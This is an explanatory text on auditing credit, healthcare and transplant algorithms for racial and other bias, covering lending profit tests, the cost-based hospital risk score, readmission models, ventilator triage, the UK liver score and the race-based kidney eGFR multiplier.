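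The researchers found significant bias against immigrants and older applicants when they measured long-run profit, but none when they used the short-run measure the company used to judge its examiners. The examiners seem to have done what the company rewarded, to the disadvantage of applicants who would have been profitable later. A decision rule based on machine-learning predictions of long-run profit could have raised profits and removed the bias, but the same method trained on the short-run measure might well have repeated it.

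Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used the timing of bank inspections in the United States to estimate default rates among borrowers at the approval cutoff. Regulators examine banks at fixed intervals to see whether they lend enough in poorer neighbourhoods, and banks lend more there shortly before an inspection. The default rate on these extra loans gives the rate at the cutoff, so three extra defaults on ten extra loans would mean a rate of about 30%. On loans to refinance a mortgage, the rates were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, too close to suggest that banks held minority applicants to a different standard. The result applies only to neighbourhoods like those where inspections change lending, and it takes the lender's information as given.

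### Comparing profits

Lenders usually charge riskier borrowers more, so another version of Becker's test compares profits instead of defaults. Take a one-year loan on which the lender gets nothing back from a borrower who defaults. To earn 5% on average, the interest rate r must satisfy

(1 − chance of default) × (1 + r) = 1.05.

A borrower with a 2% risk of default should pay about 7.1% interest, and one with an 8% risk about 14.1%. At these rates, the lender expects to earn 5% from both groups in the first example, even though their default rates differ. If it charged group B's borrowers 17%, it would earn 7.6%, and the extra profit would show that it had overcharged them for their risk.

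This reasoning assumes that competition pushes every loan towards the same expected return and that the lender cares only about its average return. Many lenders are risk-averse, meaning they want a higher return on riskier loans to make up for the uncertainty. A lender that aimed for 5% on loans with a 2% risk and 7% on loans with an 8% risk would earn 6% from A and 7% from B without treating equally risky people differently. Auditors therefore have to check whether the more profitable group is also the riskier one.

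A lender with few rivals might charge more to people who are unlikely to shop around. If some groups shop around less than others, the lender's profits would differ between groups. Coots and colleagues argue that the test is meant to detect such pricing, because American courts have accepted creditworthiness, but not "market forces", as a reason for unequal loan terms.

### An audit of 79,251 loans

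Coots and colleagues ran the profit test on three-year personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. Software made all approval and pricing decisions. The platform had estimated borrowers' race from surname and address, and their sex from first names. For each group, the researchers totaled what the lender paid out and received each month, then used those totals to calculate its yearly return.

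| Group | Default rate | Average annual rate charged | Lender's yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |

Black borrowers were charged rates 0.8 percentage points higher than White borrowers, but the lender's returns suggest that this was too little to cover their higher default rate. Hispanic borrowers also defaulted more often than White borrowers, but they paid enough extra that the lender's returns from the two groups were similar. Women were charged almost the same rates as men, though the returns suggest that they paid more than their defaults would justify. An auditor who compared only rates would therefore suspect bias against Black borrowers and miss the possible bias against women.

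Risk aversion can't explain the gaps. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans. Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, and the platform's profit targets for them were among the highest. If it had priced their loans accurately, it should have earned slightly more from them than from other borrowers, but it earned less.

The researchers then checked the risk estimates for errors. Their substitute for the platform's withheld score used the same facts about each applicant but not race or sex. It was not calibrated across groups, since it underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The platform's real score probably had the same fault, because among people charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. A regulator could repeat this comparison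 of borrowers charged the same rate without seeing the score.

Coots and colleagues also tested whether the gaps arose because men and Black applicants were better at turning down poor offers, so that the loans they did take were cheap for their risk. The gaps remained in a simulation where every approved applicant in a later set of 125,345 applications took the first offer. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the simulation had to predict profits on loans that most people had declined.

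### A correction the law forbids

When the researchers gave their model each person's estimated race and sex, it became calibrated for every group but hardly got better at distinguishing borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, rose from 0.665 to 0.667. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

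The effects on applicants would have been larger. Approval rates would have fallen by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 for men, and risen by about 1 point for other racial groups and 1.5 for women. Average interest rates would have risen by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 for men. Correcting the gaps this way would be illegal disparate treatment in the United States. Coots and colleagues thought that leaving them alone could also be unlawful, as disparate impact, but the CFPB's 2026 change removed disparate impact from the federal credit regulation.

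The fairness of the correction is also open to dispute. It would make prices match risk for each group on average, and women in particular would stop paying for other people's defaults. But race doesn't cause default, and would only stand in for facts missing from the model's data, such as whether a borrower has relatives who can help in an emergency. A Black borrower who has such relatives would pay more because others don't. Using the missing facts instead would avoid that problem, but nobody knows which ones would close the gap or whether lenders could collect them.

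The pattern doesn't seem limited to one platform. In *Credit Access in the United States* (2026), Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a credit score of 650, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on some payment in the next four years, compared with 47% of White and 39% of Asian people. The company behind the score had earlier reported no such difference, but it had inferred race from postcodes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced this result using postcodes, but found the gap when they used each person's recorded race.

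They also found that racial gaps in credit scores remained among people with the same later payment record. The score can therefore understate risk for Black borrowers as a group and still be low for many who go on to pay every bill. A calibration test would then show bias in favor of Black borrowers, while a comparison of error rates would show bias against them.

### People the lender refused

The profit test covers only people who received loans. Suppose a lender tossed a coin for each Black applicant, refused half of them and offered the rest accurately priced loans. Its returns would be equal across groups, so the test would detect no discrimination. Coots and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to prices. They also estimate that a corrected model would approve fewer Black applicants, which suggests that approvals were lenient too. But that estimate comes from applying a model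 built from funded loans to people whose repayment nobody observed.

Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or label, exists only for the people a past decision selected. It affects the lender's model as well as the audit. For example, a bank might receive applications from 1,000 people without a credit history and approve only the 100 its managers know personally, of whom four default. The bank's records would then show a 4% default rate for people without a credit history. If the other 900 would have defaulted at 15%, a model trained on those records would badly underestimate the risk of the next such applicant. An auditor who checked the model's calibration on the same 100 loans would not detect the error.

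The error can also go in the opposite direction if managers rejected good applicants for reasons unrelated to risk. Without loans, those applicants have no repayment record to show that rejecting them was a mistake.

A lender could learn whether the people it normally refuses would have repaid by approving a small random sample of them, but this would lead to some extra defaults. Blattner and Nelson used a cheaper method based on applicants' other debts. More than 90% of the mortgage applicants they studied had some other form of credit, such as a credit card or a car loan, so they could see whether refused applicants kept up those payments over the next two years. Among people who did get mortgages, falling behind on other debts was a good predictor of falling behind on the mortgage. It is still a proxy, since people may pay their mortgage before their credit card to keep their home.

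### When the file says less about some applicants

With this measure, Blattner and Nelson could compare how well a widely used credit score predicted default for all applicants, including those lenders refused. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest. The score was noisier for these groups, meaning it more often ranked a reliable person below an unreliable one.

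Noise can harm a group even if the lender treats everyone's score alike. Suppose two groups each have 50 safe applicants, with a 2% risk of default, and 50 risky ones, with an 18% risk. Group A's files identify every applicant correctly, but group B's files misclassify one in five of the safe applicants and one in five of the risky ones. The 50 applicants in B who look safe are therefore 40 safe people and ten risky ones, with an average risk of 5.2%. A lender that accepts applicants with an estimated risk below 10% accepts 50 people from each group but refuses ten safe people in B. With a cutoff of 5%, the lender accepts A's 50 safe applicants and refuses everyone in B.

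The noise could come from the model or from the data. A single model fitted mostly to White, better-off borrowers might predict poorly for other people, so the researchers trained separate models for each group and gave minority and low-income applicants more weight in training. Neither step did much to narrow the gap in accuracy. Differences in credit files mattered more. The score's AUC was 0.72 among people with one or two accounts and 0.85 among those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have such a thin file, and about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which also makes future repayment harder to predict.

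Differences of this kind explained about half of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no past defaults. The researchers suspect that less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files leave out, didn't help.

To estimate the effect of the noise, Blattner and Nelson modeled mortgage lending and varied only the quality of the credit score. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others. With equally precise scores, the approval rate for minority applicants would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of that rise would come from lenders no longer refusing applicants who were safe enough to lend to. The benefit for low-income applicants was smaller. The gap in wrongful refusals would be wider if lenders used only the credit score, so the other information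 they collect already reduces it.

These figures depend on the lending model's assumptions, such as perfect competition, but the finding about accuracy doesn't. That finding also explains how banks could apply nearly the same standard to everyone at the cutoff and still refuse many more minority applicants who are reliable borrowers.

The finding about thin files may be less general. Bakker and colleagues found that by age 30 Black Americans had about 10 accounts on file and White Americans about 11, and that missed payments rather than a shortage of accounts explained most of the difference in their scores. Blattner and Nelson studied only mortgage applicants, and counted poor as well as minority applicants. In both studies, however, early trouble with credit hurts borrowers for a long time, because a refusal or missed bill one year becomes part of the record that lenders see the next.

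### More accurate models and who gains from them

Lenders increasingly use machine-learning models, which can find more complicated patterns than a logistic regression. A more accurate model lowers some borrowers' estimated risk and raises others', and the borrowers whose estimates fall may not be spread evenly across racial groups. For example, an older model might estimate an 8% risk of default for each of 100 White and 100 Black borrowers. A newer one correctly separates them into people with a 4% risk and people with a 12% risk. If 60 of the White borrowers and 40 of the Black borrowers are in the lower-risk group, the average estimate falls to 7.2% for White borrowers and rises to 8.8% for Black borrowers, although the model never used race.

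In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used traditional and machine-learning models to predict default on American mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simple simulated credit market, the machine-learning model also widened the differences in interest rates between groups.

They considered two explanations for the wider gap. The new model might infer a borrower's race from a combination of other facts, which they call triangulation, or it might describe the relation between finances and default more accurately. They attributed most of the effect to the second explanation, in which case searching the inputs for proxies would do little to prevent it. Whether the wider gap counts as bias depends on whether the new estimates are accurate for each group. A lender can check this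 against repayment, at least for the loans it makes.

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. A logistic regression without sensitive characteristics had an AUC of 0.734 and an impact ratio of 0.67 for a disadvantaged group. A neural network raised the AUC to 0.792 but lowered the ratio to 0.58. Giving some cases more weight in training raised the ratio to 0.85 while lowering the AUC by only 0.011.

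This study is much weaker evidence than the American ones. It is a single-author preprint about an unnamed lender, although a peer-reviewed version has since appeared in the journal *Risks*. The abstract describes the disadvantaged group only as an "ethno-socioeconomic subgroup". If poverty is part of the definition, some of the gap in approvals may reflect real differences in default risk. More tellingly, among people who repaid, the logistic regression would have approved members of the group 16.5 percentage points less often than others.

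The abstract gives a 12-month default rate of 15.2% for the 20,000 applications, but only people who received a loan can default on it. Either the lender funded every application in the sample, and the study leaves out applicants the lender refused, or someone had to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid.

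## Healthcare: checking what a risk score was built to predict

Unlike loan repayment, a patient's need for extra care isn't directly recorded, so developers of a risk score have to train the model to predict something that is, such as spending, hospital stays or deaths. If this target variable reflects need less well in one group than in another, the score can be calibrated for its target and still direct help to the wrong people.

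An auditor can check for this in four steps:

1. State what the score is for, in terms of the decision it informs.
2. Find the target variable in the vendor's documents or code. The product's name isn't enough, since a "health risk" score may predict bills.
3. Choose measures of need that the model was not trained to predict, such as blood tests.
4. Compare the average need of each group among people with the same score.

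The last step is a calibration check with need as the outcome instead of the target variable.

### A score that predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, ran this check on a commercial score at a large American academic hospital. They used the hospital's records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015 and didn't contact the vendor until they had finished, so they didn't need the kind of vendor agreement that limited the hiring audits.

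The score was meant to find patients with complex needs for a programme that offered extra help from nurses and more appointments. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The model was built to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year, using the previous year's insurance claims but not race.

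The score would have appeared to favour Black patients if judged by an impact ratio. They accounted for about 12% of the records but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so their selection rate was about 1.6 times that of White patients. The score was also fairly well calibrated for cost. The researchers found the problem only when they compared how ill the patients were.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
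|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Counting diagnoses can understate need, because a patient who seldom sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The researchers therefore also compared test results. At the same risk score, Black patients had higher cholesterol and more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

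### Why cost misleads

Sicker people cost more on average, but spending also depends on whether people get care, so it is an imperfect substitute for illness. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,500 of treatment a year for White patients and $2,000 for Black patients. Even a model that predicts cost perfectly would give the same score to a White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five, since both would cost $10,000.

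In the hospital's records, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but spent more on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, time off work, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them, but could not determine from their data how much each contributed.

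### Training on another target

To estimate the size of the problem, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap in health. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile of risk scores with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation behind that figure used illnesses recorded during the year the score was supposed to predict, data no model would have in advance. It also replaced White patients only with Black ones, although some White patients below the threshold must have been sicker than some people above it. The figure is therefore not a forecast of what a fair algorithm would achieve, though it is often quoted as one.

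A second experiment better shows what a hospital could do. The researchers trained three new models in the same way but with different targets, then looked at the patients each placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of patients selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
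| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients it selected, and those patients had almost as much avoidable cost. A model trained on avoidable cost selected patients with more avoidable cost than the total-cost model did. These programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, so total cost was a poor target even for a hospital that only wanted to save money.

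Doctors made the final choice for many patients, but they did little to correct the score. Of the people who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If staff had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the Black share would have been 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The vendor then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients nationwide. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The vendor and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

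### What the finding covers

The main study tested one product at one hospital, and its best-known figures are for one score threshold. The vendor replicated the result, so the hospital was probably not unusual, and the gap in illness appeared at other scores too. But the study assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme, and it did not measure how many people became ill or died because they were left out.

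The paper's figure of 200 million people is an industry estimate of how many Americans have their risk predicted by tools of this kind each year. It is not the number of people this product scored or harmed.

The paper doesn't name the product, but Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. The company replied that the study had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true but didn't answer the criticism that hospitals used a cost prediction to decide who needed care. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the company added that the score was only one of many things hospitals should consider, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient. The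 enrolment figures suggest that this safeguard did not work at this hospital.

On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* reports that Optum was by then working with the researchers on a fix. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the study's authors, said it was "truly inconceivable" that other companies' algorithms didn't have the same problem.

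At least one vendor found otherwise. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) tested two of their own company's cost-predicting models on Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65. They compared 135,247 Black patients with the same number of White patients of similar ages. Among patients in the top 3% of scores from one model, White patients averaged 21.7 chronic conditions and Black patients 21.5. The difference was even smaller for the other model.

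Rode and Leida think it helped that their models ignore past spending and make little use of past procedures. Their sample also lacked the spending gap that distorted the hospital's score. Black patients cost about 7% more than White patients and had almost the same number of recorded conditions. This is some evidence that predicting cost does harm only where spending doesn't match illness. However, Rode and Leida counted conditions from insurance claims, without test results, so they would have missed any undiagnosed illness.

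Little is publicly known about whether hospitals' scores have changed. Obermeyer told the US Senate that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today", but named none and gave no count (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024). Obermeyer proposed that public health programmes refuse to pay for a cost prediction sold as a measure of "health needs", and that they require accuracy tests on independent data for each group. Obermeyer co-founded a company that offers such tests, currently for free. By the time of the hearing, the agency that runs Medicare had told private insurers in the programme to check their tools for bias before using them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches*.

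No one seems to have published a later independent audit of the commercial scores, so it is unclear how many still have the fault in 2026. Recent research has focused on detecting it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that could identify the least biased of the three targets using the records of 1,024 patients, which would make the check practical for a small hospital.

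Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers a test for auditors who have the scores but don't know what they were built to predict. The auditor names an outcome the score should predict, such as serious illness, and one it should not, such as high spending. The score passes only if it predicts the first significantly better than the second. A failure is inconclusive because the sample may be too small to show a real difference.

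### When treatment changes the outcome

Even a direct measure of illness can be the wrong target if some past patients received the help that the score is meant to allocate. Suppose 200 patients each have a 40% chance of an emergency stay, and a hospital enrols 100 of them in a programme that cuts their chance to 20%. About 40 of the patients left out will then have an emergency stay, compared with about 20 of those enrolled. A model trained on all 200 may score people like those enrolled as low-risk, and the hospital would then drop them from the programme that lowered their risk.

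The usual remedy is to train only on patients who did not get the help. This works if the records include every factor that affected both who was enrolled and who became ill, and if some patients of every kind did not get the help.

Analysts who ask a language model to build a risk score may get one that predicts the wrong target. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, gave such tasks to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Without a hint, none of the healthcare code from the first six models corrected this problem, and 2% of the code from the five newer models did. In 40% of the newer models' healthcare answers, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not correct it. When the instructions specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99–100% of the code was right. Auditors should therefore read the code as well as the explanation.

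### Hospital readmission

American hospitals use scores to predict which patients will be back within 30 days, so that staff can plan their discharge more carefully. Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, tested three common models on 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida. All of them missed a larger share of the White patients who were readmitted than of the Black patients. The results for one, the LACE index, were typical:

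| | Maryland, White | Maryland, Black | Florida, White | Florida, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned readmissions | 11.1% | 12.8% | 13.9% | 17.1% |
| False negative rate | 72% | 63% | 71% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 11% | 16% | 12% | 18% |

If the more serious error is failing to flag a patient who will be readmitted, these figures suggest bias against White patients. Wang and colleagues distrust that reading because readmission is a proxy for need. White and better-off patients may go back to hospital for problems that don't require it, while Black and poorer patients may stay at home when they should return. A sick patient whom the model flagged but who stayed at home would then count as a false positive. The study's Black patients did have more serious long-term illnesses on average, which fits this explanation, but the researchers had no independent measure of who should have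 returned.

Part of the difference may reflect the groups' different readmission rates, which can make error rates differ even when a score is equally reliable for everyone. The Maryland figures imply that about 24% of the White patients and 25% of the Black patients flagged by the LACE index were readmitted. In Florida, the shares were about 27% and 32%. Since flagged Black patients were readmitted at least as often as flagged White patients, a hospital would be wrong to cut back on help for Black patients because of their higher false positive rate.

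Retraining one of the models on local data narrowed the gap in false negative rates from 10 percentage points to 5 in Maryland and from 18 to 13 in Florida.

### Deciding who gets a ventilator

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Massachusetts published a scoring system for hospitals that might run out of ventilators and intensive-care beds. Patients got one to four points for the severity of their acute illness and up to four more for other serious conditions. A later revision based those additional points on short life expectancy instead. Those with six to eight points had the lowest priority.

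Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, studied 498 patients whom six Boston-area hospitals had scored in case of a shortage. No shortage occurred, so nobody lost a ventilator because of the score. Of the 79 Black patients, 12 (15.2%) were in the lowest-priority group, compared with 34 of the 419 other patients (8.1%).

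The gap is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). If one of those 12 patients had scored slightly better, the p-value would have been about 0.10. The difference between Black and White patients alone was not significant. Riviello and colleagues also cite a study of two Florida hospitals that found no racial difference in priority.

The target check is reassuring, at least for short-term survival, because the score ranked patients by their risk of dying in hospital about equally well in both groups (AUC 0.76 for Black patients and 0.78 for White patients). Black patients' lower priority may therefore reflect more severe illness, and 72% of them had COVID-19, compared with about 32% of White patients. The dispute is about the score's purpose. A hospital that wants to save as many lives as possible has reason to use it, but if discrimination has made some people sicker, the score will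 put them at a disadvantage again.

Some ethicists have suggested a lottery instead. The researchers simulated one among the 244 patients who had needed ventilators, assuming that anyone who went without would die. With a shortage of 30 ventilators, using the score led to 8 extra deaths and the lottery led to 23. With a shortage of 140, the score led to 76 and the lottery to 88, a difference that could be due to chance. The lottery didn't consistently reduce deaths among Black patients or any other group, so it would have been a poor way to close the gap.

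### The UK's liver score

In 2018 the UK began offering most livers from deceased donors according to a Transplant Benefit Score, which Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. One model predicts a patient's survival on the waiting list, and another predicts survival after a transplant. The difference between the two predictions is the benefit, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

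Younger people usually have more years to gain, so one might expect the score to favour them. But it counts only survival over the next five years, as AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* explains. Consider two invented patients:

| | Aged 30 | Aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year |
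| Expected survival with a transplant | 35 years | 15 years |
| Benefit over a lifetime | 32 years | 14 years |
| Benefit if survival counts only up to five years | 2 years | 4 years |

With the five-year limit, the older patient comes first. A limit has some justification, since predictions of survival decades ahead would be much less certain, but this one leaves out most of what a young patient could gain.

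Whether the result is bias depends on which of the scheme's two aims one considers. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists them as more years of life from each liver and fewer deaths on the waiting list. *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports that the score redirected livers from younger to older patients. Death rates also became more equal across ages, and short-term deaths on the waiting list fell. The score therefore seems to have helped reduce deaths on the waiting list, but the five-year limit makes it a poor measure of the years of life gained from each liver.

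Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, made a more serious charge, telling the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. Neither aim would justify passing over a young patient who is about to die. An auditor with the formula could test Trivedi's claim by entering the same very ill patient's data at different ages.

NHS Blood and Transplant has adjusted the score since 2018. It updated the estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was already in hospital. It later reviewed the whole system for offering livers, and planned to present draft recommendations to patient groups, patients and their families on 23 September 2025, according to PSC Support's *NLOS*.

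## Healthcare: systems that are told the patient's race

The hospital score that predicted medical bills did not use a patient's race, and its bias came from using bills as the target. Some other medical formulas include race by design, so two patients with identical test results get different answers if only one of them is Black. A matched-pair test would immediately flag any such formula. It is harder to determine whether including race makes the answer more accurate, and whether patients gain or lose from how doctors use the answer.

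### A multiplier for kidney function

Kidney function is the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly takes hours, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The result is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR. A low eGFR means the kidneys are failing.

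The first widely used eGFR formula, published in 1999, included a multiplier for Black patients, on the theory that they have more muscle and therefore more creatinine in their blood. The multiplier raised a Black patient's eGFR by 21%, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026). A later formula raised it by 16%, and one that added a second blood marker, cystatin C, raised it by 8%. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that some of the supporting studies had included few Black patients.

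The multiplier mattered most around an eGFR of 20. American patients start to build up waiting time for a deceased donor's kidney when their eGFR falls to 20 or when they start dialysis, and the time they have waited largely determines their priority. Suppose a patient's eGFR without the multiplier falls by 2 points a year:

| Start of | eGFR without the multiplier | With the 16% multiplier | With the 21% multiplier |
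|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20 | 23.2 | 24.2 |
| 2019 | 18 | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| 2020 | 16 | 18.5 | 19.4 |

A White patient with these results would start building up waiting time at the beginning of 2018. A Black patient with the same results would start about 1.4 years later, when the unmultiplied figure fell to 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159). With the 21% multiplier, the delay would be about 1.7 years.

Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, estimated the delay from the records of 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease. Their eGFR took a median of 13.9 years to fall below 20 with the 16% multiplier and 12.0 years without it, a difference of 1.9 years.

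The multiplier that caused the delay also made the average estimate less accurate for 311 of these patients, who had direct measurements of kidney function between 15 and 45. The measurements averaged 31.8, while the estimates averaged 34.9 with the multiplier and 30.1 without it.

Whether the estimates were more accurate with or without the multiplier depended on how ill the patients were. Among patients with a measured function of 20 to 25, the estimates were 5.1 points too high with the multiplier and 1.3 too high without it. At 40 to 45, the estimates were almost exactly right with the multiplier and 5.9 too low without it. Part of this pattern may be an artefact, because some people with very low measurements were probably measured on an unusually bad day, so almost any estimate will look too high for them. The reverse is true of people with high measurements.

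Multiplying every Black patient's result by the same number changes which of them fall below the threshold but not their order. An auditor who checked only how well the formula ranked Black patients would therefore have missed the problem.

### Giving back the lost time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, banned race-based estimates from its listing rules on 27 July 2022. On 5 January 2023 it began correcting the waiting times of Black candidates already on the list. Hospitals had a year to search these candidates' records for an old test result that was above 20 with the multiplier but would have been 20 or lower without it. If they found one, the candidate's waiting time was backdated to that test (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*).

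Researchers were able to measure the effect of this remedy for a biased formula, which is rare. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published the study in JAMA Internal Medicine in March 2026, using records of 181,314 transplant candidates, of whom 56,344 were Black. According to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access*, 21,119 candidates were credited with extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. Average waits are three to five years, so many would have moved up the list considerably. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 7,484 of the credited candidates had received a kidney by June 2025.

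Some of them would have received one anyway. To estimate the policy's effect, the researchers used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend in an outcome before and after a change. A common form is

transplant rate = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since the policy,

where "after" is 0 before the policy and 1 from then on. The value of b is the earlier trend, c is the sudden jump when the policy starts, and d is any change in the trend afterwards. For Black candidates, the jump was 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 7.0. Their rate then levelled off or drifted down slightly. Other candidates had no significant jump, and their later trend was similar.

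The main weakness of this method is that its estimate of the policy's effect includes the effects of anything else that happened at about the same time. The comparison with other candidates helps rule out changes that affected everyone, such as a rise in donated kidneys. It can't rule out the effect of the ban on race-based estimates five months earlier, which was also meant to help Black patients. The data began in January 2022, so the researchers had only a year to establish the earlier trend, and the ban took effect during that year. Hospitals also filed their corrections over many months, which should have produced a gradual rise instead of a sudden jump.

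Lyden and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They compared 166,099 candidates in the 14 months before and after the policy, adjusting for age, diagnosis, time on dialysis and other factors. The rate of transplants from deceased donors rose for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races. Deaths on the waiting list fell, with no apparent difference between the groups.

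A simple before-and-after comparison would have been much less convincing, because the chance of a transplant rose about as much for Asian candidates, to whom the old multiplier had never applied, as for Black candidates. Li (2024) reports in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* that after the 2022 ban, the chance of a transplant from a deceased donor within a year of joining the list rose from 23.7% to 26.9% for Black candidates and from 18.0% to 21.3% for Asian candidates.

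Moving some people up a queue should move others down. If the supply of kidneys had been fixed, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for Black candidates would have meant a loss of about 2.4 per 1,000 for the other candidates, who were more than twice as numerous. The confidence interval for the other candidates' actual change ran from a loss of 1.8 to a gain of 0.7 per 1,000. This rough calculation suggests that they lost less than they would have with a fixed supply, though they may still have lost something. The total number of transplants was growing, which would have made a small loss harder to notice.

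### Patients without old test results

Khazanchi told the Inquirer it was surprising that fewer than one in three Black candidates received extra time. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) describes a separate study by transplant researcher Jesse Schold, which found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received extra time in the policy's first year. These figures don't show how many people the policy missed, because the multiplier had not delayed every Black candidate.

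At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black patients whom the organization that manages the national list had identified as possible candidates for extra time. Of these, 109 received it. The hospital couldn't find a qualifying test result for another 104, so they did not. Among the others, 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. At two other centres, 26% and 54% of patients received extra time.

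The missing results may not have been missing at random. Schold suggests that patients with better access to care probably had more old tests for a hospital to find. Some people learn that they have kidney disease only when they need emergency dialysis, so they have no earlier results. Others had tests at clinics whose records the transplant centre couldn't see. The remedy may therefore have done least for people who had received the least care. It also covered only people on the waiting list, so it couldn't help anyone who had died before joining it or had never been referred.

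Obayemi and colleagues suggest assigning staff to help patients request old records. This could recover some of the lost time, but not for patients who were never tested.

### How accurate the new formulas are

Removing race from the formula doesn't make it equally accurate for everyone. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (An, Mokwatsi and colleagues, 2025) compared race-free formulas in several countries. In a survey of American adults, the formula based on creatinine alone put about 25% of Black adults in a worse stage of kidney disease than a formula that also uses cystatin C did, compared with 13% of other adults.

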